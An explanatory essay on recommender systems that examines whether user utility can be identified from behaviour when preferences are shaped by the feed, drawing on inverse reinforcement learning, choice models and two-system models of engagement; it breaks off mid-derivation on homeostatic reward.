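# Endogenous Preferences and the Identifiability of User Utility in Recommender Systems

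## What does a recommender maximise, and what are endogenous preferences?

A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that repeatedly picks a few items from a very large stock to show a particular user, and learns from the user's responses. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) give the Facebook News Feed, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples, and call such systems necessary for coping with the volume of content people produce each day.

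Preferences are *endogenous* when the process meant to satisfy them partly produces them. A feed that someone reads every day for years may partly produce that person's preferences. If so, a recommender's job can't be described simply as finding out what a user wants and then supplying it, because that description assumes the wants already exist and stay fixed. It also becomes unclear whether a recommender could ever work out the user's *utility*, meaning how good an outcome is for that user. Utility is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would be enough to determine it.

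### One cycle of a recommender

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. A filter that needs little computation then narrows the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a set of candidates. Next, a ranking model gives each candidate a score meant to capture the value of showing it to this user in this context. Finally, the system reorders the list for other reasons, such as avoiding repetition, because a monotonous feed may hold a user's attention today but tire them over a year.

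X, formerly Twitter, is a current example. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the company published the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026. According to X, the feed draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a global pool of posts. A neural network predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and a weighted combination of those probabilities gives the post its final score. The weights matter a great deal, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that it remains unclear how the system values different content.

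The top-ranked items form a *slate*, the set that the user sees. The user picks an item or nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google and YouTube, adds an imaginary "null item" to every slate so that ignoring the whole slate also counts as a choice. The platform logs the slate and the response. According to The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025), every scroll, play or purchase then revises the system's estimate of the user's preferences and changes what it ranks highly next time.

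The user also changes during this cycle. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the recommender's *policy* as a rule that takes the whole history of slates and choices and returns the next slate. In the paper's model, the user enters a new internal state after each round, and the next response comes from that state, which the earlier slates helped to shape.

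### The linear model of preference

To rank items, a system needs to represent users' tastes. The standard way is to describe each item by a list of numbers x, its features, and each user by a list u of the same length, the weights the user puts on those features. The value of the item to the user is the inner product u·x, which is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the features are sport and cooking, and a user has u = (0.2, 0.9). A match clip with x = (1, 0) is worth 0.2 to her, and a recipe with x = (0, 1) is worth 0.9. A programme about what footballers eat, with x = (0.6, 0.5), is worth 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57.

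*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) calls such models canonical and, by some measures, still state of the art. If the features are known, regressing the user's ratings on the items' features yields u. If neither the features nor the weights are known, matrix factorisation estimates both together from the ratings of many users.

Values are not yet behaviour. A *choice model* has to connect the two, and the commonest is the logit, in which the probability of choosing item j from a slate A is

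P(j | A) = exp(u·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(u·xₖ),

where the sum runs over everything in the slate, the null item included. Offer the user above the match clip and the recipe, and set the value of choosing nothing at zero. She picks the recipe about 53% of the time, the match clip 26% and nothing 21%. So one click on a match clip tells an observer very little: she makes such clicks a quarter of the time with her tastes exactly as they were.

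The model relies on strong assumptions, which Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) illustrate in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* with an "omniscient" recommender. Its estimate of u·x is accurate, the user's preferences stay fixed, and the model generalises correctly to items unlike any it has encountered. They also equate the user's affinity for an item with the user's utility. Under these assumptions, the best policy is simply to show each user the item with the largest u·x. They add that none of the assumptions about the recommender's knowledge holds in practice.

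Holding u and x fixed also means assuming that the fiftieth play of a song is worth exactly as much to the listener as the first, whatever they have heard in between. Such a model can still predict clicks well on average, which is why it has stayed in use for so long. But it can do so without accurately describing what goes on in the user, and many of the problems discussed below come from this difference.

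### Engagement, choice and utility

*Choice* is the act of picking an item from a slate. *Engagement* is recorded behaviour used as a measure of success, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* defines it as any score built only from the user's moment-to-moment actions. It explains that platforms rely on engagement because it provides feedback on every post. A company may care about revenue or about keeping users happy, but nobody has a good way to trace either back to the decision to show one post at one moment. Platforms also change which engagement measure they use. Before 2012 YouTube optimised for click rate, which encouraged misleading thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time.

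User utility is a third quantity, and no log contains it. The *revealed-preference assumption* connects it to the other two. It holds that people choose what is better for them, so their choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find that people rely on this assumption throughout the process of building user models, and they think it is mistaken. In their example, a guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away.

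Their formal model shows when the assumption is safe. A user consumes items one after another. While she still wants to continue, each item is worth v on average to her reflective self ("system 2"), and she gives up W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere. After every item she still wants to continue with probability q, so a session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she consumes ten items on average and gains 10 units. If better content raises q to about 0.93, the session grows to about fourteen items and her gain to about 14. In this case, a platform that lengthens sessions by improving its content also makes the user better off.

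The user may also have an impulsive self ("system 1"), which some items hook, so that she goes on to the next item without deciding to. If q stays at 0.9 and each item hooks her with probability 0.8, she consumes four more items on average after she has had enough. Each of these is worth nothing to her and reduces her gain by 1. The session again lasts fourteen items, but her gain falls from 10 to 6. A platform that measured only average session length would record the same improvement in both cases.

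How often real feeds resemble the second case is an empirical question. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed in a pre-registered audit. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This is good evidence that engagement differs from *stated* preference. It does not measure utility, because what people say about a tweet is also behaviour, and the researchers warn that ranking by stated preference might show users more of what they already agree with. Consistent with this evidence, *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) concludes from theory and simulation that optimising for engagement can greatly reduce users' utility, and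 that platforms seldom collect the data that would reveal the loss.

### Two ways to write the problem as a decision process

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual mathematical form for a series of decisions whose consequences carry forward. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The aim is to find a policy that maximises expected total reward,

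E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ],

over some number of steps, the *horizon*. A system with a horizon of one is *myopic*: it takes the best immediate reward and ignores what follows. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013) uses this form for choosing which link or product to recommend.

In that version the recommender is the agent. Ie and colleagues give a fuller version, in which the state summarises the user's demographics, declared interests, past slates of recommendations and responses to them, along with the time of day. The action is a slate, the transition function captures uncertainty about how the user will respond and what will follow, and the reward is how much the user engages. The user is part of the environment, like the board in a game, and the designer knows the reward function because the designer wrote it. In live experiments on YouTube, they found that planning beyond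 the user's next response produced more engagement than myopic recommendation.

*MTRec* (2025) instead treats the user as the agent. The state is the interaction history plus the item on the screen, and the user's actions are to click or skip. The reward is a "mental reward", the satisfaction that follows the action, which only the user can observe. The task, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, is to infer the reward function that would explain the user's behaviour. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (2017) had set up a similar problem, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the user's behaviour and the weights are unknown.

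The same terms mean different things in the two versions. For example, an "optimal policy" is a rule for composing slates when the recommender is the agent, and a rule for clicking when the user is the agent. In the second version, the recommender is part of the transition function, because the next state includes the next item on the screen, which the recommender chose. Changing the recommender therefore changes the user's environment.

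Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about the user. *MTRec* assumes that users maximise their accumulated mental reward. This extends the revealed-preference assumption over time, and it fails for someone who keeps eating chips while wanting to stop. The method has a reasonable motivation, because people click on a headline and then dislike the article, or skip a video because they saw it on another platform. The reported result of its live test was a 7% rise in average viewing time over seven days, but viewing time measures engagement, so the result cannot show whether the inferred reward tracks satisfaction.

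### Inner state and endogenous preferences

The *inner state* is everything inside the user that affects how they value an item, including tastes, beliefs, mood, habit and *satiation* (having had enough of something for now). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses "cognitive state" in nearly this sense. A recommender usually observes none of the inner state, but it may try to infer it from a record of the user's behaviour.

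A user's preferences are endogenous, as the term is used here, if recommendations help cause the preferences by which the user will judge later recommendations. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes causation in both directions, with preferences driving behaviour and behaviour, nudged by the recommender, changing preferences. In the linear model, this means that u changes over time and next month's u depends on this month's slates. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) treats the static user as the special case in which the change is always zero.

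A recommender can change users' preferences even if its designer has no intention of manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) argue that any recommender policy will influence preferences to some extent, though they acknowledge that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. They also point out that standard engagement metrics do not account for such changes. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well if the new ones kept the user engaged.

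### Alice and the sports videos

For a year, Alice has watched cooking videos on a video platform and skipped the sports videos that appear among them. In March she starts clicking on the sports videos, and by April she does so most evenings. A month of these clicks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

One explanation is *taste change*. Sports clips kept appearing at the edge of her feed, she grew used to them, and she now values them more than she did before. If the feed had left them out, she would still be indifferent to sport.

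Another explanation is *satiation*. Her liking for sport has not changed, but after a year of recipes she is tired of cooking for now, and sport was her next choice. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models this pattern by giving each item a fixed base level of enjoyment, while the enjoyment a user actually feels falls with repeated exposure and recovers after a break. If the model is right about people like Alice, she will return to her recipes.

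The last is *discovery*. Alice would always have enjoyed sports videos, but she didn't know it until one evening a clip played before she could skip it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) studies a consumer whose true preferences never change, but who acts on an estimate of them and revises it after each experience. What the consumer learns depends on which things she experiences together. If Alice always saw sports clips alongside comedy, she could not easily tell which of the two she had enjoyed. The paper shows that a consumer's evaluations can change, and even look inconsistent from outside, while her true preferences stay the same, so an observer can mistake discovery for a change in taste.

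The platform's log has a row for each slate, with the items shown, the item chosen and the minutes watched. Each explanation produces identical rows for January to April, with the same slates, skips until March and clicks after that. The log doesn't record why Alice's choices changed, but the platform should treat her differently depending on the reason. If she is tired of recipes, it should stop showing them for a while and then bring them back. If she has discovered a lasting pleasure in sport, it should have shown her sport sooner. If the feed itself made her a sports fan, it is not obvious that catering to the new taste benefits her.

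A longer log might help. A return to cooking in June would favour satiation, but not decisively, since tastes can change back. Discovery and taste change are harder to distinguish, because the new habit should last in either case.

### What it means to identify a utility

Suppose someone knows that

x + y = 10

and wants to know x. The equation does not identify x: 4 and 6 fit, and so do 1 and 9. Being told the same equation a thousand more times would not help, which is how a failure of identification differs from a shortage of data. A second equation, x − y = 2, fixes x at 6. An assumption can do part of the work as well. If x and y must be positive whole numbers, nine candidates for x remain, and x is *partially identifiable*.

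A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Two models that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*, and no amount of such data will favour either. The three accounts of Alice are observationally equivalent on her log from January to April. To choose between them, the platform needs another kind of data or an assumption, and a wrong assumption can produce a single answer as easily as a right one.

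We can ask whether a recommender could recover Alice's utility from what it observes, and with which data and assumptions. A separate question is whether she has one fixed utility to recover. If she only discovered that she likes sport, she does, even if the log is poor evidence of it. If her tastes changed, perfect readings of her mind in January and April might differ on which evenings were well spent. Some economists would reply that tastes never change and only circumstances do, but that is a claim about how best to describe people, and a longer log would not by itself establish it.

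## What does behaviour reveal if the user's utility is fixed?

Suppose a user's tastes never change. She never tires of anything, she already knows what she likes, and a single fixed reward function r describes how good each moment is for her. An observer can watch her for as long as he wants and knows exactly how the app responds to everything she does. Even under these conditions, which are easier than any real recommender will face, her behaviour does not determine r, for reasons unrelated to changing preferences.

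The user is the agent here, as in inverse reinforcement learning. She takes an action a in a state s, such as the page in front of her, and the next state is s′. Her *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much future rewards count for her. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. She tries to maximise the expected total of these discounted rewards.

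### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a way to change a reward function without changing what it is best to do. Choose any function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each state a number. Then replace the reward for every step with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Now add up the extra terms over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting as usual:

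[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except Φ(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the user does. She can't choose her starting state, so her best plan stays the same.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and give a documentary page a potential of 100 and every other page 0. Opening the page adds 90 to the user's reward, each further step on it subtracts 10, and leaving it subtracts 100. If she opens the page and leaves at the next step, the 100 is discounted to 90, which cancels the 90 she gained by opening it. She behaves just like someone with no special feelings about documentaries, although her reward function looks like that of a person who loves opening them and hates closing them.

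Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged too. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards can make a different policy optimal.

Engineers like this result because it lets them give a learning program hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, without changing the goal. But it is a problem for anyone trying to infer the reward from behaviour. Watching the learning itself doesn't help much either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives the shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. With the right starting estimates, the two make the same updates throughout, and their behaviour is indistinguishable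 under a broad class of policies.

### Noisy choices

A user who always chooses optimally reveals only which actions are best. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Real users are less consistent, which is useful because how often a user picks one option over another suggests how much better she finds it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much noisy choices reveal. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the user takes action a in state s. In their model she maximises the expected discounted total of

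r(s, a) − λ log π(a|s),

where the added term rewards her for keeping her choices varied, and the positive number λ sets how much that matters. A large λ makes her choices nearly random, and a λ close to zero makes her nearly a perfect optimiser. Her best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp{ [r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)] / λ }.

Here v(s) is the *value function*, the total she can expect from state s onwards, and E[v(s′)] is its average over the states that might come next. This is the logit model again, except that an action's appeal now includes the future it leads to as well as its immediate reward.

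Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The observer can estimate π from a long enough log, and we assume he also knows λ, γ and the probability of each next state, but he doesn't know v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any v, meaning any assignment of numbers to states, the formula gives a reward function under which the observed policy is exactly optimal and v is its value function.

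Counting the unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. The last two terms of the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping never changes the optimal policy. Cao and colleagues showed that, for a noisy agent in one known environment, the rewards given by the formula are the only ones that fit the agent's behaviour.

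Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and an app has two tabs, Clips and Films. At each step the user either plays the next video on the same tab or switches to the other tab. In a very long log, she plays the next video 80% of the time on Clips and 50% on Films. The table gives two of the infinitely many reward functions that fit this behaviour.

| Action | Observed probability | Reward if v = 0 on both tabs | Reward if v = 2 on Clips and 0 on Films |
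|---|---|---|---|
| Play on Clips | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Leave Clips | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Play on Films | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Leave Films | 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.49 |

The last entry for leaving Clips, for instance, is log 0.2 + 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.39. An entry's sign has no meaning by itself, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the user's choices.

The two columns disagree about something basic. If v is zero on both tabs, the user enjoys playing a clip more than leaving. If v is 2 on Clips, she would enjoy leaving more, and she keeps playing only because that keeps her on a tab that will be worth more to her later. The log is identical in both cases. (If part of the state is inside the user, v also puts a value on being in one frame of mind rather than another, and her clicks leave that value open too.)

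Fitting a logit model directly to clicks gives the v = 0 column, even if no one chose to set v to 0. Cao and colleagues point out that many standard inverse reinforcement learning methods similarly make the tacit assumption that the person is myopic.

### A second environment

The two columns predict different behaviour when future rewards don't affect the user's choice. If the same user became completely myopic (γ = 0), she would choose by immediate reward alone. On Clips, she would still play on 80% of the time under the v = 0 column, but about 40% of the time under the other. A redesign in which both buttons led to the same randomly chosen tab would have the same effect, because her choice would no longer influence what came next. Observing her under either condition would show which column is wrong.

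Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an observer sees noisily optimal behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments with different transition probabilities. Mark the second set with a tilde. The pair is *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a

has no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is a constant. When that holds, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, provided that any single reward explains both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more intuitive account of when this fails: someone can find one potential for each environment such that the two shaped rewards come out the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse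 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sharpens the result into a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and extends the analysis to three environments.

Observing a user in two environments can identify her reward only if her actions affect what she sees next, and affect it differently in each environment. Suppose two versions of an app choose very different videos, but both autoplay the next one regardless of what she does. Her actions have no consequences in either version, so they don't reveal how she values one state against another. Even when her actions do have different effects, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the estimated reward if the equations only just have a unique solution.

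Platforms do have second environments, because they constantly test one ranking algorithm against another. The theorem applies only if r is the same in both environments. This section assumes that it is, but anyone who thinks recommendations change tastes would deny it.

An assumption can sometimes replace a second environment. If the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, one environment can be enough, as long as the user's actions have sufficiently varied effects. Behaviour can also refute this assumption. On the Clips tab, four-to-one odds in favour of playing would require Clips to be worth about 1.54 more than Films, but the even odds on the Films tab would require the two to be worth the same, so no state-only reward fits this user. Another method is to observe her choices as she approaches a known deadline with a known final payoff, assuming that her reward stays the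 same throughout. Under suitable conditions, the way her choices change as less time remains identifies the reward up to a constant.

### Which ambiguities matter

Nobody needs to know a reward function exactly if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build their analysis around this idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They work out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged, and which would leave the answer unchanged for each use of the reward. The data are good enough for a given use if every change thatPreserves the data also preserves the answer.

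By this standard, much of the ambiguity is harmless. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy in the *same* environment, noisy behaviour is good enough, because shaping never affects which policy is best. Noisy comparisons between short stretches of experience reveal even more. With unlimited data, they leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. Perfectly accurate comparisons are less informative than noisy ones, because someone who always picks the better option reveals only an order, whereas someone who makes more mistakes when the options are close also reveals how close they are. But this advantage depends on the errors following exactly the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues warn that people rarely behave like that.

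Using a learned reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose pressing "next" leads half the time to a video the user loves, worth 1 to her, and half the time to one she hates, worth −1, so the average is 0. A learned reward of −5 for the loved video and 5 for the hated one also averages 0, so it predicts the same presses. If the platform then improves its ranking so that the loved video always comes next, pressing "next" is worth 1 to her, but the learned reward puts it at −5. A system that relied on this reward would rate the improvement as a large loss.

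Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. The learned reward could imply any expected value there, however well it fitted the old data. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If r depends only on the current state and action, the ambiguity in the "next" example goes away, but the ambiguity between the two columns for Clips and Films remains and also produces wrong predictions once the app changes.

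This is the normal case for a recommender, because using an inferred reward to choose a new policy changes the user's environment. Accurate predictions of what users do under the current ranking are therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward reflects what would be good for them under a different ranking.

### When the user may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the user turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, a rule that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

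Any reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π. A party guest who empties the bowl of crisps may love crisps and plan well, or he may want to stop but plan impulsively. He may also want nothing at all and have a planner that makes him eat regardless, or detest crisps and reliably do whatever is worst for him. More data can't rule out any of these explanations, because π already specifies what he would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a result on how badly a system can do when it doesn't know R. Whatever the system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

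Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the guest's utility. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the utility, and they show that this measure doesn't single out the sensible answer. It therefore can't be relied on to rule out a guest who hates crisps and has a planner that always picks the worst option, even though that theory seems like the kind of contrived one scientists often reject.

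Running the planner on the reward in any planner and reward pair that fits produces π, so the shortest program for the pair is nearly a program for π. A few more lines can turn π into a pair with a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. A few lines can also turn it into a pair with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a *greedy* planner that takes the best immediate reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest available. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also takes very little code, so a person's true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple. Penalising long-running programs doesn't solve the problem either.

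These results hold for any programming language in which such small operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann argue well for the further claim that a sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, though it remains a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the reversed reward is a problem even without the conjecture, because a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

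People still work out what their friends want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them. Even the modest assumption that people do better than choosing the worst option every time rules out the crisp-hater with the perverse planner. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair, in which whatever the guest did was what he wanted. That amounts to an extreme form of the revealed-preference assumption. To reject this pair as well, the observer needs some view about when people make mistakes.

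Such views can come from evidence about people in general. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which explicitly learning how people fall short of the best choice can improve estimates of what they want. Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in with a strong hand. She may want the money and judge her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and judge from his confident manner that he has a better hand. If her reasoning were a computer program, its code would show which information she used. With a human player, someone would first have to work out what the signals in her brain represented.

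The theorem rules out inferring preferences without any assumptions about rationality, but not with a few good ones. The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions to trust and who gets to choose them.

### Long sessions with little benefit

The two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues is one such assumption in precise form. Keep v, W and q as before, and write p for the probability that an item hooks the user's impulsive system 1. Her reflective system 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, taking into account what system 1 is likely to do once she is there. Her expected gain from a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T], are

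E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

unless E[S] would be negative, in which case she stays away and both are zero. The term p/(1 − p) is the average number of items she consumes after she has had enough.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, her gain is 10 − p/(1 − p) and her session lasts 10 + p/(1 − p) items. As a platform raises p, the *moreishness* of its content, its engagement figures improve and her gain falls until she quits. At p = 0.9 she consumes nineteen items and gains 1. At p ≈ 0.909 she consumes twenty and gains nothing, and if p rises any further, she quits altogether. The longest sessions this platform can achieve therefore leave her no better off than if she had never opened the app.

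Recording session lengths in more detail, or for more sessions, doesn't solve the problem. In the model, a session's length is the sum of two independent random parts, one that depends on q and another that depends on p in the same way, so swapping q and p leaves the whole distribution unchanged. For example, let v = 3 and W = 1. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 gains 16, while a user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 gains 1, yet both have the same distribution of session lengths, with a mean of fourteen items. A short survey after each session might distinguish them.

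Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because content that hooks people may also be better. If the average value of an item is 2 + 0.4p, then for the earlier user with q = 0.9, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens her session from ten items to eleven and raises her gain from 10 to 11. Raising p further lengthens her session but reduces her gain.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content that maximises engagement can differ from the content that is best for the user for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. It follows that engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is worth roughly the same. If p never exceeds α and every v lies within β of some v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user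 at most

2βE[T*] + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where E[T*] is the length of a session with the content that is best for her. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05, v₀ = 2 and sessions of ten items, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a gain of roughly 10. If p can reach 0.8, the bound rises to 9.2, which guarantees almost nothing. Unfortunately the platform can't read α or β off its engagement data, so it needs some other reason to believe they are small.

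### Users who try to steer the algorithm

The user in that model doesn't try to influence the feed, but many people skip things they would enjoy so that the app won't show them more of the same. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, the user's system 2 determines whether to engage with an item, and system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise total engagement. It is given a description of how each type of user behaves, and it updates its estimate of the user's type after every response.

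In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for 50 minutes on average and calm music for 20. If she always accepts both, the algorithm gets more listening time by playing the singer. To change that, she has to accept the singer less than 40% (20/50) of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later, and other listeners who do want the singer make it harder for her to stand out.

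Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. The horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort and brings no direct reward, such as an extra click to show disinterest. These results describe a model in which the algorithm has already learned how users behave, so they don't show how far ahead real listeners look.

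Differences in how far ahead users look make a log harder to interpret. Any system that treats each choice as a judgement of the song will infer that a far-sighted fan who turns the singer down 60% of the time is lukewarm. A short-sighted fan accepts everything, and can look just like someone for whom the singer is the better choice. In Cao and colleagues' terms, the difference lies in v, the part of the explanation that behaviour in one environment does not determine.

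### Users who are still learning

Even a user with fixed tastes may not know them yet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries several film genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. A predictor observes her choices but not how much she enjoys them, and has to estimate her reward function while she is still trying genres.

What a recommender can learn from a user's choices depends on how she learns. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average shortfall, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. For such a user, predicting that her last choice is the best option works well. Over T choices, the total loss from acting on that prediction is at most 1 plus the bound on her own total shortfall. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards. Once she has settled on thrillers, the recommender can't tell from her choices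 whether comedies are nearly as good or far worse, and it needs to know this when it runs out of thrillers.

Her utility is easier to recover if she never becomes fully consistent. Suppose she picks each genre with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is her current estimate of its reward and β measures how closely she follows her estimates. If those estimates converge on the truth, her early mistakes have less and less effect on the share of her choices that goes to each genre. Counting her choices then recovers the rewards up to an additive constant, if β is known. With β = 1 and long-run shares of 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, thrillers are worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than documentaries.

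This learner can choose any option at any step, which a person using a feed can't do. If documentaries never appear on her slates, her estimate of them is unlikely to improve, and a low count of documentary choices may mean only that the recommender stopped offering them.

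## Can one fixed utility cover a user whose inner state changes?

An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in sunshine, but one utility function covers both kinds of day if the weather is part of the state. We can treat the user's inner state the same way. We can use a single function r(s, θ, a) for Alice in both January and April, where s is her outward situation, θ is her inner state and a is what happens, so that a change in her inner state changes θ but leaves r fixed.

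Neuroscientists and economists have both built detailed theories on this idea, and they explain a surprising amount of behaviour that looks like changing tastes.

### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's reward by its effect on the body. Let H = (h₁, …, h_N) be the current levels of whatever the body regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature, and let H* be the ideal levels, or *set point*. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its set point:

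D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), with n > m > 1.

An outcome that shifts the body by K has a reward equal to the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose fullness is the only variable and its set point is 10. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from 10. A meal adds 4 to fullness.

| Fullness before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
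| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth 48 to a very hungry animal and −16 to a full one, even though the function D is the same in both cases. An observer who couldn't measure fullness might think the animal had stopped liking food.

One unmet need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. If the hungriest animal in the table is as far from its set point for water as for food, the meal reduces its drive from about 90.5 to 66.0, so the reward is about 25 instead of 48. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of this effect in real animals, including that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

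The theory also covers behaviour that at first looks perverse. In one experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals received the cue without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In a simulation, an agent with a fixed drive function learned to warm itself at the cue because a small deviation in temperature then prevented a larger one later.

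If the animal discounts the future (γ < 1), maximising this reward is equivalent to staying as close to the set point as possible. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …].

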